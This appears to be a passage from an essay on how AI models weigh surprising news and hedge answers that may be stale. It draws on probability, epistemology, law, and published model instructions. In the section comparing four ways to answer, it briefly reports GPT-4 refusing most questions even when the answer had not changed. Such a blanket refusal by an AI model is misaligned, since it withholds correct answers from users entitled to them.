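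General knowledge helps a model judge some claims about events it doesn't know. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a test in which a model judged 800 invented claims about such events and named its basis for each verdict. The model reported having no reliable basis for 17% of the claims about the 2024 World Economic Forum, many of which resembled old conspiracy theories, compared with 55% to 63% for each of the Paris Olympics and three other events. These figures depend on the model's own account of its reasoning, but the pattern is plausible. General knowledge is enough to dismiss a story about immortality through rabies, but not a false report that a man of 80 died of a stroke.

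### A rule that handles both errors

The solution is to judge a surprising claim mainly by the independent evidence for it. Many journalists soon independently report a real, major event, which rarely happens with a hoax. The table compares the rabies story, as it stood on June 25, with the capture of Maduro once major outlets had reported it. The prior for Maduro's capture is the 0.5% chance used earlier, spread over 15 months. The calculation uses a likelihood ratio of only 100 for a second outlet's report, because the two outlets may share some sources.

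| Step | Trump's death from rabies | Maduro's capture |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds for the week | 1 to 900 | 1 to 13,000 |
| Original report | unknown site, × 50 | established outlet, × 95,000 |
| Other coverage | none after 18 days, × 1/100,000 | second outlet with its own reporters, × 100 |
| Final probability | less than 1 in a million | 99.9% |

The true story, about Maduro, started out about 14 times less likely than the false one about Trump. A model would get the Maduro story wrong if it rejected whatever seemed improbable, and the Trump story wrong if it accepted whatever it retrieved. The same calculation gets both stories right, and its conclusions would hold even if the illustrative ratios were far off.

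The amount of evidence a model should require depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. If wrongly declaring someone dead is *k* times as bad as failing to report a death, the model should accept a report of a death only when its probability is above *k*/(*k* + 1). This threshold is 83% if *k* is 5 and 99% if *k* is 99. A high threshold does little harm when the person is famous, because stronger evidence usually arrives within hours. For a private individual, stronger evidence may never arrive, and the model then has to leave the question open.

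A model can start with a neutral query, open the pages it intends to cite, and group those that share a source. It can then check for other changes that would follow if the report were true, such as a successor taking office. If it still can't clearly accept or reject the report, it should search again. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher whom NPR interviewed, found that asking a chatbot to take a second look at the evidence and sources usually improves its answer.

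Reports are still hard to judge in the first hour after a real event. An early report from a little-known local site can be true, and the lack of other coverage doesn't yet count against it. With a ratio of 50, a report from that site about a man of 80 is at most 5% likely to be true, so the model will be slow to accept some true news. Lowering its threshold enough to accept those reports would also make it accept about 19 false ones for each true one.

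## What to say when an answer may be out of date

When a model has no search tool or its search fails, it can't check whether a fact has changed, but it still has to reply. If its training data names a prime minister and it estimates a 27% chance that he has left office, it can name him, name him with a warning, or decline to answer. The choice depends partly on when it is proper to claim to know something, which is an old problem in philosophy.

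### The parked car and the president

Jonathan Vogel set out the problem in *Are There Counterexamples to the Closure Principle?* (1990). Someone parks a car on a city street and, a few hours later, clearly remembers where it is. Most people would say the driver knows where the car is. But thieves take cars from city streets every day, and the driver has no special reason to think this one is safe, so most people would hesitate to say the driver knows that nobody has stolen it.

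Vogel gives a similar example about the president of the United States. People who follow the news say they know who the president is, but few would say they know that the president hasn't died in the last few minutes, even though such a death would make their answer wrong.

These judgements conflict with closure, the principle that anyone who knows something and correctly deduces a consequence from it also knows the consequence. A driver who knows that the car is where they left it can deduce, without checking, that nobody has driven it away, so they should be able to know that too.

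John Hawthorne's *Knowledge and Lotteries* (2004) shows how widespread the problem is. A person with one ticket in a huge lottery doesn't seem to know that it will lose. Yet they might claim to know that they won't be able to afford a safari this year, which implies that the ticket will lose. Almost any everyday belief about the present or future implies something similar. High probability doesn't seem to be enough for knowledge, since making the lottery ten times larger doesn't change most people's judgement about the ticket.

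The main replies differ over which judgement to give up.

| Reply | Does the driver know where the car is? | Does the driver know that nobody has stolen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scepticism | No | No |
| Closure is false (Fred Dretske, Robert Nozick) | Yes | No |
| The standard for "know" varies between conversations (Stewart Cohen, Keith DeRose, David Lewis) | Yes in casual talk, no once someone raises theft | The same |
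| Knowledge depends on the person's practical situation (Hawthorne, Jason Stanley) | Yes if little depends on it | The same |
| Closure is true and the driver knows both | Yes | Yes |

Hawthorne finds problems with all of these but leans towards the view that knowledge depends on the person's practical situation. On that view, the same memory can be good enough for small talk but not for a decision with serious consequences. Similarly, the search threshold falls as a wrong answer becomes more harmful.

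Nozick's reply helps a model less than it helps the driver. He held that a person who knows something wouldn't believe it if it were false. The driver passes this test for the car's location if the most likely way for the car to be somewhere else is that the driver parked it there and would remember doing so. A model that names a prime minister fails the test, because the most likely way for it to be wrong is that the prime minister left office after the training cutoff, and the model would still give the same name.

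The chance that a model's answer is out of date is also much larger than the chance of theft in the puzzle. If thieves take one car in 300 each year, the chance that they take a particular car within three hours is about 1 in 900,000. If national leaders stay in office for four years on average, the chance that a particular leader has left since yesterday's news is about 1 in 1,500. For a model whose information is 15 months old, the chance is 27%, and few philosophers would call the model's answer knowledge. The puzzle is closer to a model's situation when the risk is small, as with the 0.2% chance that a woman of 40 has died.

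### When a flat statement is proper

Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that people should assert something only if they know it. If a friend says "Your lottery ticket didn't win", the ticket holder can fairly object on learning that the friend hadn't heard the result, even if the ticket did lose. People also challenge assertions by asking "How do you know?", which would be a strange question if assertion didn't require knowledge.

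Other philosophers set a lower standard. Jennifer Lackey argues that it is enough for a claim to be reasonable to believe, and Matthew Weiner that it is enough for it to be true. Weiner explains the lottery case by saying the friend misleads the ticket holder, who will assume the friend has heard the result. Both explanations lead to much the same advice for a model. A user who reads "The prime minister is Keir Starmer" will assume the model has current information, so the model should not say this flatly unless a change is very unlikely.

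When an answer may be out of date, a model can state a dated fact that it does know, such as "Keir Starmer was prime minister in September 2025". It can add "and may have left since" without contradicting itself. If it said "Keir Starmer is prime minister, but he may have left office", it would be making a claim and then withdrawing it.

The same standard applies to denials. ChatGPT flatly denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro ("That didn't happen"), although its training data ended before that day. It could have said that Maduro was in power at its training cutoff and that it had no information about the attack.

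Past-tense wording is also useful when a person comes up only in passing. A warning that an actor may have died would be absurd in a film recommendation, and "She won the award in 2019" is true whether or not she is still alive.

### How the law treats missing people

Courts have long had to decide whether to treat a missing person as alive. Under English common law, they normally assume that someone known to be alive on one date stayed alive for some time afterwards, depending on the person's age and health and how much time has passed. After seven years without news, the court may presume the person dead. The seven-year period comes from English statutes of 1604, on bigamy, and 1666, on leases that lasted for someone's lifetime. Some American states now use a shorter period.

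India's Evidence Act of 1872 contains both rules. If someone was alive within the last 30 years, anyone who says the person is dead must prove it. But if people who would naturally have heard from the person have heard nothing for seven years, anyone who says the person is alive must prove it.

The passage of seven years is, by itself, weak evidence that someone has died. A woman of 40 has only about a 1.5% chance of dying in that time. Silence from her is much stronger evidence. Suppose she would have had a 99% chance of contacting her family if she were alive. Hearing nothing is then about 100 times as likely if she is dead, which raises the probability of her death to 60%. In the English case *Chard v Chard* (1956), a husband had remarried in 1933, 16 years after anyone had last heard of his first wife. The court still treated her as having been alive at the time of the second marriage,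 because she would have been only 44 and nobody likely to have heard from her had come forward. A model should likewise give silence more weight when it comes from people who would have known than when it comes from others.

The Indian act also lets a court presume that a state of affairs continues if less time has passed than such things usually last. This rule resembles a hazard rate, but it gives a yes or no, and a model needs a probability. If the average tenure in an office is four years, a court could presume after 15 months that the same person still holds it, even though the chance of a change is already 27%.

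Legal presumptions determine who must produce evidence, not what is probable. Under the 30-year rule, a man last seen at 70 is still presumed alive at 99 if nobody can show that his family expected to hear from him. A court needs such presumptions because it has to divide an estate or rule on a marriage. A model usually doesn't have to give a verdict, so it can tell the user how old its information is.

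### What Anthropic tells its models

Anthropic publishes the instructions it gives Claude models in its apps. Its *System Prompts* (2026) explains that these instructions provide the current date at the start of every conversation. They don't apply to programs that other developers build on the models, so those developers have to supply the date themselves.

The cutoff instructions are similar for all recent models. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) instruct the model to answer as a well-informed person from May 2025 would if talking to someone from today. For current office-holders, it should give its latest information, say that this may be outdated, and suggest web search. It should mention its cutoff only when relevant. The instructions don't mention deaths, so questions about whether someone has died fall under the general rule that the model should neither confirm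 nor deny events after the cutoff without search.

If the model has a search tool, it should search first. Under the November 2026 version of the Opus 4.6 prompt, the model should use a tool that could supply missing information rather than ask the user to look it up. Before saying that it lacks access to something, it must check whether a suitable tool is available but not yet loaded. The instructions for Claude Opus 4.7 also call for another search if the first results don't address the question.

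These rules are sensible, but they leave the model to decide how strong a warning to give. Anthropic asks for one wherever the model's knowledge "could be superseded", which covers questions about who the British prime minister is and, taken literally, what the capital of France is. In its prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also asks the model to flag any name or figure it can't verify, to say that it doesn't know when it has no basis for an answer, and to keep caveats brief. A model that strictly followed the broadest of these instructions would attach a short warning to almost every answer.

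The rule against confirming or denying recent claims has a similar gap. If a user mentions that Starmer has resigned, a model with a September 2025 cutoff can't confirm it, but it can say that the news would be unsurprising, because British prime ministers have changed often in the last decade, and that a report of Donald Trump's resignation would be more surprising. The rule allows such comments, but a model might also follow it by giving the same noncommittal reply to both claims.

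Anthropic is stricter about medicine. Since at least October 2026, it has instructed Opus 4.6 in its prompt not to give a dose of a child's over-the-counter medicine from memory. If the model can't find the product's label online, it should send the parent to the printed label, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. The rule applies only when someone says the medicine is for a child, and it exempts health professionals asking for work. Refusing is reasonable because a small error could harm an infant, and the parent probably has the label at home.

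### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) advises models to express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does. The need is greater when the model is less sure or a wrong answer could do more harm. Outdated information is one of five causes of uncertainty on its list. The document ranks the possible results from best to worst:

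1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

Whether a model should hedge depends on how good or bad each outcome is, not just on how the outcomes rank. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 unit, or 0.9 with a caveat. If a wrong answer does 4 units of harm when stated confidently and 1 when hedged, the model should hedge unless it is at least 97% sure. If the confident wrong answer does only 2 units of harm, the threshold falls to 91%. A model that is 95% sure that Trump is still president should therefore hedge in the first case but not in the second.

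Dated answers don't fit the ranking well. If a model says that Starmer was prime minister in September 2025, the statement is still true even if he has since left office. It also gives the user a name to start from and a reason to check, so it is often better than no answer.

OpenAI tells its models to express doubt in ordinary language, such as "If my information is up to date", and to avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. One of its examples of a good reply names a baseball team's players "As of August 2023".

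In another example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. OpenAI approves of a reply that searches the web and gives an estimate of 6,972,807 for January 2025. It rejects a reply that the population is "currently" 6,109,644 according to the 2022 census, because that figure is probably out of date. But Paraguay's population can't have grown by 14% in little more than two years. The two sources must differ on how many people lived there in 2022, so the newer figure isn't necessarily better. The rejected reply would have been accurate if it had given its figure as the 2022 census count. A better reply would give both figures and round them, as OpenAI recommends for uncertain numbers.

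OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes an August 2026 update to the document that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

### Facts that developers write into prompts

A developer can sometimes remove the doubt by supplying the fact. The Opus 4.6 prompt includes the line "Donald Trump is the current president of the United States" and gives the date of his inauguration, January 20, 2025. Willison attributes this line partly to the model's knowledge cutoff, which can't be the whole explanation because the model's reliable cutoff came four months after the inauguration. Its training text probably contained far more pages that described Joe Biden as president. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which have later reliable cutoffs of August 2025 and January 2026, came out without the line.

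The line can become outdated. Anthropic rewrote much of the Opus 4.6 prompt between February and November 2026 but left this passage unchanged. It has no date and no warning that it might expire, so if Trump left office, the model would keep naming him until someone edited the prompt. Under the other cutoff instructions, the model should be cautious about office-holders, but it would probably give more weight to a flat statement from the developer. It would be safer to write that Trump began a term on January 20, 2025, that is due to end on January 20, 2029. The model could then compare those dates with today's date and allow for an early departure.

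The notice about export controls in the Claude Opus 5 prompt is much better written because it dates each event and warns that the situation may have changed since. Anthropic also put the notice in the prompt of an older model.

Another passage in the same prompt, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), is out of date. It explains why some questions meant for Claude Fable 5 go to Opus 5 instead. In July it warned that users might be confused because "it's very recent!" By November, Anthropic had added the names of two newer Fable models but kept that phrase. The passage also still quoted a description of Opus 5 as the company's "next-most-capable model", although Opus 5.5 was already out.

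Sometimes a prompt has to correct an outdated fact that the model learned thoroughly in training. In its prompts, Anthropic tells models to recommend the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders instead of the one run by NEDA, another charity, because NEDA's line has been permanently disconnected. Older web pages often list NEDA's number, so a model relying on memory could send someone in distress to a disconnected line. The replacement helpline could also close one day.

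Each fact a developer supplies ages from the date the developer last checked it, so developers should put that date next to the fact. If a notice naming a prime minister is six months old, the model can apply the usual turnover rate to those six months instead of the much longer time since its training cutoff.

### Four ways to answer one question

Suppose it is December 5, 2026, and a user asks a model with a September 2025 cutoff who leads a country. The earlier estimates give a 5% chance that the American president has changed and a 46% chance that the British prime minister has. The best wording depends on how the user reacts to it.

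The table sets the harm from relying on a wrong name at 100 and the trouble of checking at 10, so a well-informed user should check whenever the risk that the name is wrong is above 10%. The table is based on the assumptions that nobody checks an unqualified answer, that half of users check an answer with a date attached whatever the risk, and that checking always finds the right name.

| Wording | Example | Average cost at 5% risk | Average cost at 46% risk |
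|---|---|---|---|
| Flat answer | "Keir Starmer." | 5 | 46 |
| Dated answer | "Keir Starmer, as of September 2025." | 7.5 | 28 |
| Answer with a probability | "Keir Starmer in September 2025. There is about a 54% chance that he still is." | 5 | 10 |
| Refusal | "I can't say who holds the office now." | 10 | 10 |

The flat answer does well at low risk and very badly at high risk. A date alone is only a partial solution, because users still have to work out how often the officeholder changes. The probability does best in both columns because users can judge from it whether checking is worthwhile.

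Refusing looks as good as giving a probability at high risk, but only because these users can easily check. A refusal would leave someone who can't check with nothing, and even a 54% chance of the right name may be better. Refusing also withholds correct answers the model could have given. In Zhang and Choi's test, GPT-4 declined to answer most questions even when the answer hadn't changed.

The loss from dated answers depends heavily on how many users check them. At high risk, it falls from 28 to 14 if nine in ten users check, but rises to 42, almost as bad as a flat answer, if only one in ten does.

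A model can convey the risk without a percentage by giving a date and a reason the answer is likely or unlikely to have changed. For Britain, it could say, "Keir Starmer was prime minister in September 2025, but the office has changed hands often in recent years, so check before you write to him." For the United States, "Donald Trump, whose term runs until January 2029" is enough for most purposes. Both answers follow OpenAI's preference for ordinary language, and users can see which answer to check. If the user is making an important decision or asks how sure the model is, it should also give a percentage.

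### How readers respond to caveats

Experiments suggest that readers notice hedging. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right. They relied less on its wrong answers, though some still followed them. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. This favours "I don't have information after September 2025" over "Information may be outdated".

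Expressing uncertainty in numbers may reduce trust less than expressing it in vague words. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, reports experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range around a figure lowered trust only slightly, while saying in words that the figure was uncertain lowered it more. This is some evidence against OpenAI's default of avoiding percentages, but a range around an unemployment figure is different from a probability that someone is still in office.

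Neither experiment shows what happens when people see the same caveat every day. Suppose a model gives 100 answers about heads of government, each with a 27% chance of being stale, and 900 answers about other topics, each with a 0.1% chance. About 28 of the 1,000 answers will be stale. If the model adds a caveat to every answer, fewer than 3% of the caveats will accompany a stale answer, and users will have good reason to ignore them. If it adds caveats only to the answers about heads of government, about 27% of them will accompany a stale answer, and about one stale answer will go without a caveat.

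When a model adds caveats to only some answers, readers may assume the others have been checked. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear et al., 2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without one. A model that warns about prime ministers but not about chief executives could therefore make its stale answers about companies more convincing. It should base its caveats on its estimate of how likely each kind of fact is to have changed, not on whether the question sounds like news.

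A needless caveat usually wastes a few seconds of reading, but a confident error can send a letter to the wrong minister or upset a family, so caution is better whenever the risk is more than slight. With the values in the table, answering without a caveat is better than sending the user to check only while the chance of a change is below 10%. At the historical turnover rate, the chance that a national leader has changed passes 10% about five months after the cutoff, which is roughly when many models are released.
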